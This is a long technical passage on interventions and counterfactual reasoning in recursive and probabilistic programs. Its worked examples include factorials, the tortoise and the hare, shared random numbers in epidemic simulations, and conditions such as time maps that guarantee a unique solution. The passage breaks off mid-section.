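Román's result doesn't conflict with the theorem, because the two operators do different things. With Román's construct, the user supplies the diagram and the language derives a formula from it, without having to change a definition inside a program. OmegaC starts from a program that can produce the outcome under any setting of its variables, and the task is to change the setting everywhere it matters.

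### Making one step reachable

OmegaC can intervene only on variables in scope, which are those the program can refer to where the do occurs. It cannot intervene from outside a function on a variable inside it, or on an unnamed value such as x + 2 in 2 × (x + 2). This seriously restricts interventions on recursive programs, where most of the interesting variables are inside a function that calls itself.

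*A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* shows how to intervene on one call in a model of a diabetic patient's blood sugar. A recursive function called euler takes the patient's state at one time, computes the state a tenth of a time unit later, and calls itself on the result. Each call has its own copy of the state, u, so the program defines a function τ outside euler, and every call passes its state through τ before using it. Normally τ returns the state unchanged. To give the patient more food at one time only, the user replaces τ with a function that increases the food component when t is 0.5 and otherwise leaves the state alone.

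Formally this is an intervention on every call, since every call uses the new τ, but its effect begins in just one of them. Similarly, if we change the factorial's rule for result in the source code to "11 if n is 3, otherwise as before", the factorial of 5 becomes 220. For Fibonacci, a test for n = 2 would apply to all three calls with that argument. The rule could test for RL alone only if the program passed each call its position in the tree.

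Wang and colleagues object that OmegaC's operator requires an unusual way of evaluating programs. In their library, the programmer declares "intervention points", named places where the program accepts interventions. Their example is a car that has fuel with probability 0.8 and a working battery with probability 0.9, and starts if it has both. The programmer declares a point for the fuel but not for the battery. A user can then ask what happens if someone fills the tank, but would have to change the model to ask about replacing the battery. The declaration is part of the function's type, so a reader can see in advance what can be changed. In a recursive program, intervening on a point that all calls share would affect every call, and intervening on one call would require a separate point for that call.

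### Replacing a rule instead of a value

Setting a variable to a constant cuts it off from all its causes, and few real interventions do this. A doctor may double a dose that still depends on the patient's weight, or a new law may change how prices respond to costs. In both cases the intervention replaces the rule that determines the variable with another rule.

OmegaC's do accepts any expression as the replacement, and the paper adapts an example of Pearl's to show the range. A court orders two riflemen, A and B, to shoot a prisoner with probability 0.7. A's calmness C is a random number between 0 and 1, and if it is below 0.3, A fires out of nerves whatever the order. B fires only on the order. The prisoner dies if either of them fires, which has probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79. Two of the paper's six questions, the ones about A not firing and about needing both shots, concern a prisoner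 who has already died. For a prisoner whose fate is still open, all six interventions have the following effects, taking one half for the two chances that the paper leaves unspecified:

| Intervention | New rule | Probability of death |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.79 |
| A does not fire | A = 0 | 0.70 |
| A's nerves spread to B | B fires if C < 0.3 | 0.79 |
| It takes both shots to kill | D = A and B | 0.70 |
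| A is 20 percent calmer | C = 1.2 × old C | 0.775 |
| An attempt to stop A works half the time | A = 0 or old A | 0.745 |
| Stopping A also stops B half the time | A = 0, and B = 0 or old B | 0.35 |

The word "old" in the last three rows is necessary because C = 1.2 × C, read as an equation, has only the solution 0. In OmegaC, the C on the right is the value the variable would have had without the intervention, much as the right-hand n in Wentworth's n=n-1 comes from the calling copy.

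Witty, Lew and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis*, go further and count any edit to a program's source code as an intervention. Their example is about whether a student's belief in her own ability helps her succeed at a research project, or whether only her skill matters. In the program, belief is a random number centred on skill. Replacing this line with b = 5 represents an imaginary pill that fixes her belief. Encouragement from her advisor adds 3 to the centre of the distribution, so her belief still depends on her skill. Testing her skills beforehand raises her average skill by 2 and, because she now knows how good she is, divides the spread of her belief by 100, which takes two edits.

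The editing function for the pill replaces every statement in the program that assigns a value to b. For the four-line program with two assignments to x, this gives z = 9, as Icard's definition does. The programs that Witty and colleagues edit have no loops or calls of their own, so the question of which copy to change doesn't arise, as it would in a recursive program. A rule appears once in the text however many calls use it, so editing it changes all of them unless the new rule contains a test that singles one out.

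They tested the method on simulated data from a model in which belief did matter, with ten students in each of four groups: no intervention, pill, encouragement and test. The program gave a low probability to an effect of belief when it had data from only the first group, because skill could explain all of that data. The probability rose as they added the experimental groups. A simulation of forty students is only a demonstration, but it illustrates why the exact form of an intervention matters. A learner that treated encouragement as the pill would be using the wrong model for a quarter of its data.

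### Changing how many variables there are

Some interventions change the size of a run. The factorial of 4 uses 15 variables, and setting n to 6 in the top call raises that to 21. Setting a call's result usually makes the run smaller. If we fix the result of one call to fib(2) while computing fib(5), the two calls below it drop out, and the total falls from 15 calls to 13. Fixing all three calls to fib(2) leaves 9. The infinite diagram covers every possible run, so its variables stay the same, and the intervention only changes which ones affect the answer.

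Icard's exam example involves new individuals as well as new steps. A variable N gives the number of students, and a loop from 1 to N decides whether each student brought a pencil. If 20 students come without pencils and there are 22 spare ones, everyone is prepared. An intervention then sets N to N + 5. If someone always puts out as many pencils as there are students, there are 25 pencils and everyone is still prepared. If the number of spare pencils stays at 22, there are too few, and the example's rule is that nobody then gets one, so all 25 students are unprepared.

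The intervention doesn't specify whether the five new students bring pencils. In this calculation they don't, but the program would choose at random whether each of them does. The answer to "what if five more had come?" can therefore be a probability even when we know everything about the 20 who did come. Strictly speaking, N + 5 is a new rule, not a fixed value, so it fits Icard's definition of an intervention only once we know N.

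We can also make the opposite mistake. The model has a variable for whether student 23 is prepared, and the definition lets us set it to "true" even when N is 20. The program would run, but the result would describe a student who doesn't exist.

### Stating an intervention

A complete description of an intervention on a recursive program answers the following questions.

- Which variable does it change? If the value has no name, or the name is inside a function that the intervention can't reach, someone has to rewrite the program first.
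- Which copies does it change: the call at a certain position, all calls with a certain argument, or every call?
- Do the calls that a changed call makes inherit the change, or do they go back to the original definition?
- If the program overwrites the variable, does the new value last for the whole run or only until the next assignment?
- Is the replacement a constant or a rule? If the rule mentions the variable itself, does it mean the old value?
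- Does the changed program reuse the random draws of the original or make new ones? In Wentworth's notation a modified copy makes new draws, while OmegaC evaluates both versions on the same random outcome.
- If the change brings new calls or individuals into the run, where do their values come from?

For instance, "set fib(2) to 10" becomes "in the run of fib(5), replace the result of the call at position RL with 10, and leave every other call as it is". This program has no random draws and overwrites nothing, and the change adds no calls, so the remaining questions don't arise, and fib(5) returns 14.

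## Asking what would have happened in a run already observed

Intervening on a program shows what a new run would do, but we often want to know about a run that is already over. For example, a patient who took a drug and stayed ill may ask whether a larger dose would have cured her. The answer should use everything the actual run revealed, including about chance events.

Suppose Cheryl ate a banana this morning and got a migraine, and we want to know whether she would have had one without a potassium deficiency. Nobody has tested her for the deficiency. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps:

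1. Abduction: infer the noise variables from the observations.
2. Action: intervene on the model, here by replacing the equation for K with K = 0.
3. Prediction: solve the changed model with the noise from step 1.

Cheryl has both a banana and a migraine on 170 mornings in 1,000. On 162 of these she is deficient, so M equals K and U_M must be 0. On the other 8 she is not deficient, so U_M must be 1. If we set K to 0, M equals U_M, so she would still have had a migraine on 8 of the 170 mornings, or about 5 percent. For a morning we know nothing about, do(K = 0) gives a 10 percent chance of a migraine.

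This answer depends on how the noise enters the equation for M. Suppose the model instead draws a number between 0 and 1 and gives Cheryl a migraine if the number is below 0.9 on a deficient morning or below 0.1 on any other. Every probability stays the same, with or without interventions. But on the 162 deficient mornings we know only that the number was below 0.9, and on one in nine of them it was also below 0.1. She would have had a migraine anyway on those 18 mornings and on all of the other 8. That is 26 of the 170 mornings, or about 15 percent.

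We could not find out which equation is right by experimenting on Cheryl, because the two models make the same predictions for every experiment. Balke and Pearl (1994) point out in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that, in general, one probabilistic model is compatible with several sets of equations, each with its own counterfactual answers. The probabilities alone often still give useful bounds on these answers. Here, if U_M is independent of the other noise, the bounds are the two answers above, 8/170 and 26/170.

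### Keeping the old noise

In Wentworth's notation, do(morning, K=0) makes a copy of the model that draws its own random numbers. The copy's chance of a migraine is 10 percent, whatever happened in the original. With randomness in the model, this do therefore answers "what would happen if" and leaves "what would have happened" unanswered. For the second question, we have to give the copy the old noise:

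```
do(morning, K=0, U_M=morning.U_M).M
```

Here "morning" is the run that took place, and morning.U_M is the value of the noise in that run. If we don't know that value, we have to use abduction to find its probabilities.

This works only if the program draws the noise as a separate variable. Perov, Graham and colleagues (2019) point out in *MultiVerse* that probabilistic programs usually hide it inside another variable's random draw. In one of their examples, a measurement Y is the sum of two unknown quantities, X and Z, and some noise. Suppose all three average 0, with standard deviations of 1 for X and Z and 2 for the noise, and we observe Y = 6. We divide the 6 in proportion to the variances (1, 1 and 4), so we expect X and Z to be 1 each and the noise to be 4. If Z had been 0, we would expect Y to have been 5. But if the program draws Y directly from a bell curve centred on X + Z,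 it doesn't record the noise. Setting Z to 0 makes it draw Y again with new noise, which averages 0, so the expected value is only 1.

The second number would be correct if the question were about a second measurement with its own noise. To get the first number, Perov and colleagues add random procedures that store their noise as a separate variable. When the user enters an observation, the procedure computes the noise that would have produced it.

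### The tortoise and the hare

Icard applies the three steps to the race between the tortoise and the hare. His program is

```
T_0 := 1;  H_0 := 0
while H_t < T_t:
    T_(t+1) := T_t + 1
    H_(t+1) := H_t
    if Flip(1/4) then H_(t+1) := H_t + Unif(1,7)
```

Flip(1/4) determines whether the hare jumps, and Unif(1,7) determines how far. In the observed run, the hare jumped one place on its first turn, stayed put on its second, and jumped three places on its third, which ended the race. We want to know whether it would still have caught up if it had not jumped on its first turn.

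| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tortoise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hare, observed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | (race over) |
| Hare, if H_1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | ? |

Abduction is easy here because we can infer the random choices from the positions. The flips on the three turns were success, failure and success, and the two jumps were 1 and 3. The action step sets H_1 to 0. In the prediction step, the hare still stays put on turn 2, because that flip failed, and jumps three places on turn 3. It reaches 3 while the tortoise is at 4, so it hasn't caught up by time 3.

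The race now continues to a fourth turn, which the observed run never had. We know nothing about that turn's random choices, so they keep their original probabilities. The tortoise will be at 5, so the hare, at 3, must jump at least two places to catch up. Its flip succeeds with probability 1/4, and six of the seven distances are long enough, so it catches up by time 4 with probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14, or about 21 percent.

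The answer is quite different without the observations. If we set H_1 to 0 and draw everything else afresh, the hare catches up by time 4 with probability 0.38, since it gets three chances to make a long jump. We know from the observed run that it would have wasted the first chance and jumped only three places on the second.

The result depends on how Icard defines an intervention. His machine reads its random numbers in order from a tape, and an intervention only prevents it from writing to the chosen variable. On turn 1, the machine still reads a flip and a distance, although it can't use them to move the hare, so turn 2 gets the same flip as before. If we deleted the turn-1 jump from the program instead, turn 2 would read turn 1's success and its distance of 1, turn 3 would read the failure, and turn 4 would read the jump of 3. The hare would then be at 4 when the tortoise was at 5, and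 the probability of catching up by time 4 would be 0 instead of 3/14.

### Two executions with the same noise

We can also organise the three steps by writing the model twice, once as it was and once with the intervention, and having both copies share the same noise variables. Pearl calls this a twin network. From an observation about the first copy we can learn about the noise, and therefore about the second copy.

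OmegaC does the same with two executions of a program. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* illustrates this with a guessing game. The player picks a number c, the computer draws a number ω from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two differ by at most 1. The counterfactual question is whether a player who picked 1 and lost would have won with 4.

| ω | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
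| c = 1 (actual) | win | win | win | lose | lose | lose | lose |
| c = 4 (counterfactual) | lose | lose | lose | win | win | win | lose |

Each column is one possible value of the noise, which both executions share. Since she lost, ω was 3, 4, 5 or 6, each equally likely. Picking 4 would have won in three of these four cases, so the answer is 3/4. In a new game, picking 4 wins with probability only 3/7.

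In OmegaC's notation, with x for the result, the query is (x | do(c → 4)) | (x = lose). The x in the condition has no do attached, so the condition applies to the game she actually played. A user can also put a condition on the changed execution. In the blood sugar model, for example, *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* supposes that giving the patient extra food at an unknown time prevented a dangerous low. Conditioning the changed execution on that outcome makes it more plausible that the food came early in the day.

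The method also works for long simulations. In another of the paper's examples, a car hits a pedestrian who has stepped out from behind an obstacle, and one frame of video survives. The program simulates the car, the pedestrian and a driver who brakes on seeing someone, and renders the scene as images. Conditioning on the frame and the crash gives probabilities for the car's speed and everyone's starting position. Repeating the simulation from the same starting positions with the car at the speed limit shows that the driver would very probably have crashed anyway.

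### When the intervention changes which calls happen

In the guessing game, each run draws one random number, so the two draws clearly correspond. A recursive program may make different calls after an intervention, and then we have to decide which draws in the two runs correspond.

A game starts with a player rolling a die. If she rolls a 6, she rolls once more, and that roll is her payoff. Otherwise the game starts again, which in a program is a recursive call. In the observed run she rolled 2, 6 and 5, so the game restarted once and she received 5. What would she have received if her first roll had been a 6?

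The answer depends on how we identify the random numbers:

- If the program reads them in order from a tape, the tape says 2, 6, 5. The first roll uses up the 2, although the intervention overrides it, and the payoff roll reads the next number. She receives 6.
- If each number belongs to a particular call, the second call had a payoff roll of 5, but the first call never made one. Her payoff is a new roll, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6.
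- If the game has a single payoff variable that all the calls share, its value was 5, and she receives 5.

All three programs describe the same game. The payoff is uniform in each, and it stays uniform if someone forces the first roll to be a 6. Like the two equations for Cheryl's migraine, the programs differ only in their counterfactuals.

With ordinary dice, she would have thrown the die at a different moment, and we can't infer from the observed run how it would have landed. We therefore can't take either the 6 or the 5 as the payoff she missed, and naming by call fits this case. Tape order is right when the random numbers lie in a fixed sequence, as in a shuffled deck, where the next card is the same whatever the player's reason for drawing it. A shared variable suits a payoff fixed in advance, such as a prize in a sealed envelope.

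To name the rolls by call in Wentworth's notation, the program has to pass the noise from each call to the next, as the altered factorial passed its base case.

```
game = Model {
    noise  = new_table()     # random rolls for every call
    k      = 0               # number of this call
    roll   = noise[k].roll
    payoff = noise[k].payoff
    rest   = do(game, k=k+1, noise=noise).result
    result = (roll == 6) ? payoff : rest
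}
```

The counterfactual is then `do(game, roll=6, noise=game.noise).result`. Lazy evaluation fills in an entry of the table only when a run reads it. Replacing `noise[k].payoff` with `noise[0].payoff` gives the version with a shared payoff.

Even when we name random draws by call, we still have to choose how to match calls if the starting argument changes. Suppose a program counts down from n to 1, adding one die roll per call, and with n = 3 it rolls 2, 6 and 5. With n = 2, the total would have been 2 + 6 = 8 if we match calls by depth, or 6 + 5 = 11 if we match them by argument. If each call is a day of preparation for an exam and the argument is the number of days left, matching by depth corresponds to the exam being a day earlier, and matching by argument to the student starting a day later.

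### Random numbers in disease simulations

Epidemiologists meet this problem when they simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine. They usually start both simulations from the same seed, which determines the whole sequence of random numbers, so both read the same tape. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), most such models take all their random numbers from one central generator, and the two simulations quickly diverge after their first difference.

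Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, show how this happens with two people who cannot infect each other. The program uses the first random number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease. If person 1 does, it uses the second for the incubation time and the third for person 2's infection. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation time and uses the second number, instead of the third, for person 2's infection. Vaccinating person 1 can therefore change whether person 2 catches the disease, although the model contains no such effect. In the diagram of what the code computes, an arrow runs from person 1's infection to the position on the tape, and another from that position to person 2's infection.

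Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a name for the event, such as "infection, person 2". The same seed and name always give the same number, however many other draws the program has made. An earlier paper, *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation* (Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2011), named random choices by their position in a program's execution so that an inference algorithm could store and reuse them.

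Giving each type of event its own tape partly fixes the problem. In the example, person 2's infection then keeps the same noise, but person 2's incubation time does not, because it moves from second to first place on its tape when person 1 stays healthy. A simple test is to add a placebo vaccine. If anyone's outcome changes, the program's noise is mismatched, although a program that passes the test may still have other mismatches.

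Mismatched noise does no harm to the average outcome of each scenario over many runs. It does make claims about individuals meaningless, such as the claim that the vaccine saved person 2. It can also make the estimated difference between the scenarios less precise. With M pairs of runs and outcomes Y₁ and Y₀, the variance of the estimated difference is

(Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)) / M.

Sharing noise between two runs reduces variance if it makes their outcomes rise and fall together, but Cheryl's two equations show that it doesn't always do so. For the effect of her deficiency on migraines, the variance per pair is 0.18 with independent noise. It falls to 0.16 if both runs compare the same number with 0.9 and 0.1, but rises to 0.36 if they share U_M in the original equation, because the same value of U_M that prevents a migraine in one run causes one in the other.

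### What counts as the same event

A modeller who names events must decide which events in two runs are the same. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who has an appointment with an infectious health worker. In the alternative scenario, that worker is absent and an equally infectious colleague takes the appointment. If the noise is assigned to the appointment, the patient's outcome is the same in both scenarios, because the risk is the same. If it is assigned to the pair of patient and worker, the alternative scenario needs a new draw, and the model gives no definite outcome for this patient.

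The first choice assumes that the workers are interchangeable once the model accounts for their infectiousness, protective equipment and so on. The second allows for something particular to the two people that the model leaves out. Buffalo and colleagues argue that software cannot make this choice automatically, because the choice is part of the scientific model.

A name that includes the person but not the day is a bad choice because it gives her the same infection draw every day, which turns daily luck into a lifelong susceptibility. Including the day's number of cases in the name is also a mistake, since any intervention that changes the case count would then change everyone's draws too.

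The programming language OmegaC ties the identity of a random variable to the program's structure, because an intervention can change the path the program takes. MultiVerse, another such language, numbers its draws in order by default, and users must name the draws by hand if their program can take different paths. If an intervention sends a MultiVerse program into a branch that the observed run never entered, the program draws the random values there from their original probabilities, as we did for the hare's fourth turn. Perov and colleagues note that a proper structural causal model would instead draw the values for both branches beforehand. The two methods give the same probabilities for a single question, but drawing beforehand keeps the answers to several questions about the same run consistent.

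### Adding individuals

Some counterfactuals add people who were never there, such as the five extra students in Icard's exam example. In the observed run, everyone was prepared. The program, slightly simplified, is

```
M := does someone put out one pencil per student?
N := number of students
C := N if M is true, otherwise a random number of spare pencils
for i from 1 to N: S_i := did student i bring a pencil?
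E := are there enough spare pencils for those without one?
for i from 1 to N: A_i := S_i or E     (student i is prepared)
```

If we know that M is true, everyone would still have been prepared with five more students. If we know that M is false, and that students rarely bring pencils and spare ones are usually scarce, there were probably just enough pencils, and five more students would probably have been too many. If we don't know whether M is true, the observation that everyone was prepared is evidence for M, because it would be surprising if M were false.

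Icard doesn't specify the probabilities, so the ones used here are illustrative. M is true with probability 1/2. If M is false, there are at least 20 spare pencils with probability 0.10 and at least 25 with probability 0.02. In the observed run, twenty students came, none brought a pencil, and all were prepared. This raises the probability of M from 1/2 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 10/11. If M is false, there were at least 20 spare pencils, and the chance that there were at least 25 is 0.02/0.10 = 1/5. If five more students had come, also without pencils, everyone would have been prepared with probability 10/11 + 1/11 × 1/5 = 51/55, or about 93 percent. For a new exam with 25 students who bring no pencils, the probability is only 51 percent.

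The counterfactual keeps M, the draw for the spare pencils, and the first 20 students' values, and needs new draws only for students 21 to 25. Reading from a tape happens to work in this program because the new draws come last. If the program counted the spare pencils after the loop over students, it would give students 21 to 25 numbers that the observed run had used for the pencils.

Ibeling and Icard ask a similar question about aircraft on a radar screen. Given the observed blips, would at least two aircraft have been dangerously close if there had been five more? The original aircraft keep the positions we infer from the blips, and the model generates positions for the five new ones. The new aircraft might have caused blips too, but this doesn't contradict the evidence, which concerns only the actual run.

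New individuals also need names that leave existing names unchanged. If a simulation numbers people in order of birth, and a vaccine saves a woman who then has a child, everyone born later moves up by one and gets someone else's random noise. Buffalo and colleagues suggest naming a child by its parent and its place among that parent's children, so that the extra child doesn't change anyone else's name. They add that some models may need to include the time of birth as well. If an intervention prevents a woman's first pregnancy, her next child becomes her first, and under the simpler scheme it would get the noise of the child who was never born.

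## Infinite regress and how to test for a unique solution

A question about an intervention has a definite answer if the changed model has exactly one solution. Finite models without cycles always do, as *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) proves, because we can solve their equations in causal order. (A model with a cycle may have no solution, as *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) points out.)

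This proof needs a starting point, and the results in the factorial diagram don't have one. The result of call 0 depends on the result of call 1, which depends on the result of call 2, and so on without end. Such a chain is called an infinite regress. It contains no cycle, since no result depends on itself, but a model with an infinite regress can have several solutions or none.

### Four endless chains

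Peters and Halpern give the simplest example. Every variable is 0 or 1, and the equations are

```
X_1 = X_2,   X_2 = X_3,   X_3 = X_4,   ...
```

Suppose each person in an endless queue repeats what the person behind them whispers, so that X_n = X_{n+1} for every n, where each variable is 0 or 1. The equations have exactly two solutions, one with every variable 0 and one with every variable 1. Nothing in the model favours either, because nobody started the message. Intervening on one variable determines only that variable and the ones before it. Under do(X_5 = 1), the variables X_1 to X_5 are all 1, but those from X_6 on can still be all 0 or all 1.

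Peters and Halpern also mention a chain whose solutions are much harder to find, in which X_i is half of X_(i+1) if X_(i+1) is even, and 3X_(i+1) + 1 if it is odd. If the variables can be any positive integers, X_1 can have any value, because each variable can be twice the one before it, as in 5, 10, 20, 40, .... The difficulty is in finding all the solutions that stay below some fixed limit. These must repeat, as 1, 2, 4, 1, 2, 4, ... does. Whether any other repeating pattern exists is part of the Collatz problem, which mathematicians have worked on since the 1930s.

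Another chain has no solution. Let the variables be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), with X_i = X_(i+1) + 1 for every i. If X_1 is 3, then X_2 is 2, X_3 is 1 and X_4 is 0, which leaves no natural number for X_5. A larger X_1 leads to the same problem further along the chain. If we also allow negative numbers, every value of X_1 gives a solution, so whether a solution exists depends on the range of the variables as well as on the equations.

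The philosopher Stephen Yablo published a more surprising example in 1993. Each variable is true or false, and X_i is true exactly when all the later variables are false. Suppose some X_i is true. Then all the variables after it are false, including X_(i+1). But everything after X_(i+1) is also false, so its rule makes it true, which is a contradiction. So no variable can be true. But if they are all false, the rule for X_1 makes it true, which is also a contradiction. Yablo meant this as a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") in which no sentence refers to itself. As a causal model, the equations have no solution even though they contain no cycle.

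The factorial program produces a regress of its own if it starts below zero. From n = −1 it never meets the base case, so its results have to satisfy

```
f(−1) = −1 × f(−2),   f(−2) = −2 × f(−3),   f(−3) = −3 × f(−4),   ...
```

Setting every result to 0 satisfies these equations. If the results must be integers, this is the only solution. Apart from the sign, f(−1) equals f(−2), 2 × f(−3), 6 × f(−4), 24 × f(−5) and so on, so it is a multiple of every factorial, and the only such integer is 0. If we allow fractions, f(−1) can be any number. Choosing 6, for example, gives −6, 3, −1 and 1/4 for the next four results.

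The question mark in the diagram for the factorial of 4 stood for f(−1), so in the integers it has to be 0. A computer running the program never computes this 0, because it keeps opening new copies until it runs out of memory.

### When a solution must exist

A regress has a solution if we can list its variables as X_1, X_2 and so on, there are no cycles, and every variable has finitely many possible values and finitely many direct causes.

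To see why, take the first n equations in the list. They involve finitely many variables, so we can satisfy them all by giving arbitrary values to the variables whose own equations are not among the n and then computing the others in causal order. This gives a partial solution for every n. Since X_1 has finitely many possible values, at least one occurs in infinitely many partial solutions. We choose such a value and keep only the partial solutions that have it. Infinitely many remain, so we can choose a value for X_2 in the same way, then one for X_3, and so on. These choices satisfy every equation, because each equation mentions only finitely many variables, and some partial solution that satisfies the equation agrees with our choices for all of those variables.

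This argument does not apply to the chain X_i = X_(i+1) + 1, because its variables have infinitely many possible values. The first n equations can hold only if X_1 is at least n, so no value of X_1 occurs in infinitely many partial solutions.

In Yablo's chain, each variable has only two values but infinitely many direct causes. We can satisfy the first n equations by making X_(n+1) true and every other variable false. As n grows, the one true variable moves further down the chain, and in the limit every variable is false, which is not a solution. If each variable depended only on the next two, the argument would apply, and the chain would have three solutions, which are the repeating pattern true, false, false and its two shifted versions. If each variable depended on the next hundred, the chain would have 101 solutions.

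These conditions do not guarantee a unique solution. The whispering queue meets all of them, since each variable has two possible values and one direct cause, but it has two solutions.

### Time maps

Ibeling and Icard guarantee exactly one solution by requiring a time map, which gives every variable a number (0, 1, 2 and so on) such that each variable's equation uses only variables with smaller numbers. Many variables may share a number, and a variable may have infinitely many direct causes.

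With a time map, we can build the solution in stages. A variable numbered 0 can't depend on any other variable, so its equation gives it a value. Noise variables are also numbered 0, and we take their values as given. The equations for the variables numbered 1 use only values from stage 0, so each has just one possible result. Likewise, the equations at every later stage use only values from earlier stages. There may be infinitely many stages, but each variable has a finite number, so we reach it after finitely many of them. Each variable can take only one value, so there is only one solution.

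A time map also remains valid when someone sets variables to chosen values, because the intervention replaces equations with constants, which don't depend on anything. Finding one time map therefore shows that the model has a unique solution both as it stands and after any such intervention. Replacing an equation with a new rule can invalidate the map, because the new rule might use variables to which the map assigns larger numbers.

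The whispering queue has no time map, because X_1 would need a larger number than X_2, X_2 a larger number than X_3, and so on. If X_1 had the number 50, the numbers would fall below zero by X_52.

No finite set of experiments could reveal this defect. Ibeling and Icard consider an infinite list of claims. For each i, the list says that setting X_(i+1) to 1 makes X_i equal to 1, and setting it to 0 makes X_i equal to 0. Any finite selection of these claims is true in some model with a time map, because the variable with the largest index in the selection can have a fixed value. But no model with a time map makes all the claims true.

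Peters and Halpern state a weaker condition that also guarantees a unique solution. They require only that the dependence is well-founded, which means that no endless chain leads from a variable to one of its causes, then to a cause of that cause, and so on. Suppose such a model had two solutions that differed at some variable. They would also differ at one of its direct causes, since otherwise the equation would give the variable the same value in both. Repeating this argument gives an endless chain of causes, which contradicts the condition. A similar argument shows that at least one solution exists, since a variable we could not compute would have a cause we could not compute.

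A time map is sufficient but not necessary for a model to be well-founded. Suppose a program picks a natural number N at random and returns Y, the factorial of N. A time map would have to give f(n) a number of at least n, because f(n) comes after f(n−1), f(n−2) and so on down to f(0). Y could depend on any of these variables, since N could be any natural number, so no natural number is large enough for Y. Yet any chain of causes that starts at Y first moves to some f(n) and then reaches f(0) within n steps. Y therefore has exactly one value for every N, even though the model has no time map.

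### Testing the factorial

Whether the factorial has a time map depends on how we name its calls. If we name them by argument, the variables are f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, with the equations f(0) = 1 and f(n) = n × f(n−1). Mapping each f(n) to n gives a valid time map, so the model has a unique solution and do(f(3) = 11) has a unique result. Programmers use the same method to prove that a recursive program stops. They look for a natural number that gets smaller with every call.

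If we name the calls by depth, each has its own variable n_k, and result_k uses result_(k+1) whenever n_k is not 0. A time map must work for every value n_k could take, so it would have to assign result_0 a larger number than result_1, result_1 a larger number than result_2, and so on forever, which is impossible.

The failure reflects a real danger, because changing a call's argument can make the program run forever. In a run that starts from 4, call 2 normally receives the argument 2. If we set its argument to 7 instead, it returns 5,040 and the whole run returns 4 × 3 × 5,040 = 60,480. If we set it to −1, the program never stops. It also never stops if we set it to 1.5, because the argument goes from 1.5 to 0.5 to −0.5 and misses 0. Naming the calls by argument removes the danger because the diagram then has no n_2, so it can't represent a call that receives the wrong argument.

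We could instead change the base case from n = 0 to n ≤ 0, so that the program stops whatever number it starts from. The diagram by depth would still fail the test, because an intervention could set n to 1 in every call. The equations would then become result_k = 1 × result_(k+1), as in the whispering queue. But that intervention changes infinitely many variables. If an intervention changes only finitely many, the argument falls by 1 per call below the deepest change until it is 0 or less. From there on, every result comes from a base case, and we can compute the results above it one by one. A modeller who rules out infinite interventions can therefore rely on a unique solution without a time map.

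### One answer and the whole model

If we allow fractions, the original model for the factorial of 4 has infinitely many solutions. They differ only in call 5 and the calls after it, so result_0 is 24 in all of them.

A program can return an answer when its equations have no solution. Let count(0) = 1 and, for every other integer n, count(n) = count(n−1) + 1. The program computes count(4) = 5 in five calls. But if the values must be natural numbers, the equations for negative n have no solution, so no assignment satisfies the whole model. Conversely, the equations for the factorial of −1 have exactly one solution in the integers, but the program never returns it.

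To trust a particular answer, we need to look only at the variables the program used to compute it. If the program has stopped, there are finitely many of these and they form no cycle, so their equations allow only one value for the answer. Any solution of the whole model must agree with it. This makes precise Wentworth's claim that the infinite part of a diagram doesn't matter if lazy evaluation never reaches it.

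It also means that we can't always know in advance whether a question has an answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Icard shows that a similar limit applies to the arrows of a program's causal diagram. If one variable directly affects another, a search through all interventions will eventually find two that show it, but if it doesn't, the search may go on forever. A time map is useful because it is a guarantee that a modeller can check, but no procedure can find one for every program that has one.

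### Undefined values

Instead of excluding programs that might not stop, we can give their missing results a value of their own, "undefined". We begin with every variable undefined and apply all the equations again and again. In each round, an equation gives a value only if the values from the previous round are enough to determine it. For the factorial this produces the following table, where a dash means undefined:

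| Round | f(−2) | f(−1) | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 3 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| 4 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | – |
| 5 | – | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 |

Each further round adds the next factorial but no value for any negative n. If we continue forever, f(n) has a value for every n from 0 up and is undefined for every negative n, just as when we run the program.

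Computer scientists call this result the least fixed point. It is a fixed point because applying the equations again would leave it unchanged. The assignment that gives 0 to every negative argument is also a fixed point, but it includes values that the procedure never produced. The least fixed point has the fewest defined values, and all other fixed points agree with it wherever it is defined. In the whispering queue, the chain that adds 1, and Yablo's chain, the least fixed point leaves every variable undefined.

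The method requires that new information never changes a value that an equation has already given. A rule such as "return 0 if f(−1) is undefined" would break this requirement. No program could carry out this rule in general, because it would have to wait forever to find out that f(−1) is undefined.

Interventions can make undefined variables defined. If we set f(−3) to 5, the next rounds give f(−2) = −2 × 5 = −10 and f(−1) = −1 × −10 = 10, while f(−4) stays undefined. Conversely, setting the argument of a call to −1 makes the results above that call undefined.

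Icard's 2017 paper uses a stricter convention, in which a variable has a value only if the entire program stops. If the hare never catches the tortoise, its position after two turns is also undefined, even though the program has already computed that position. Ibeling and Icard later dropped this requirement and allowed programs to run forever, as long as they eventually write a value for each variable.

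### Recursion that stops by chance

In a program with random choices, the question is how likely it is to stop. Suppose that each call makes two further calls with probability 0.6 and otherwise makes none. Let q be the probability that a call finishes. It finishes if it makes no further calls, or if it makes two and both of them finish, so

q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

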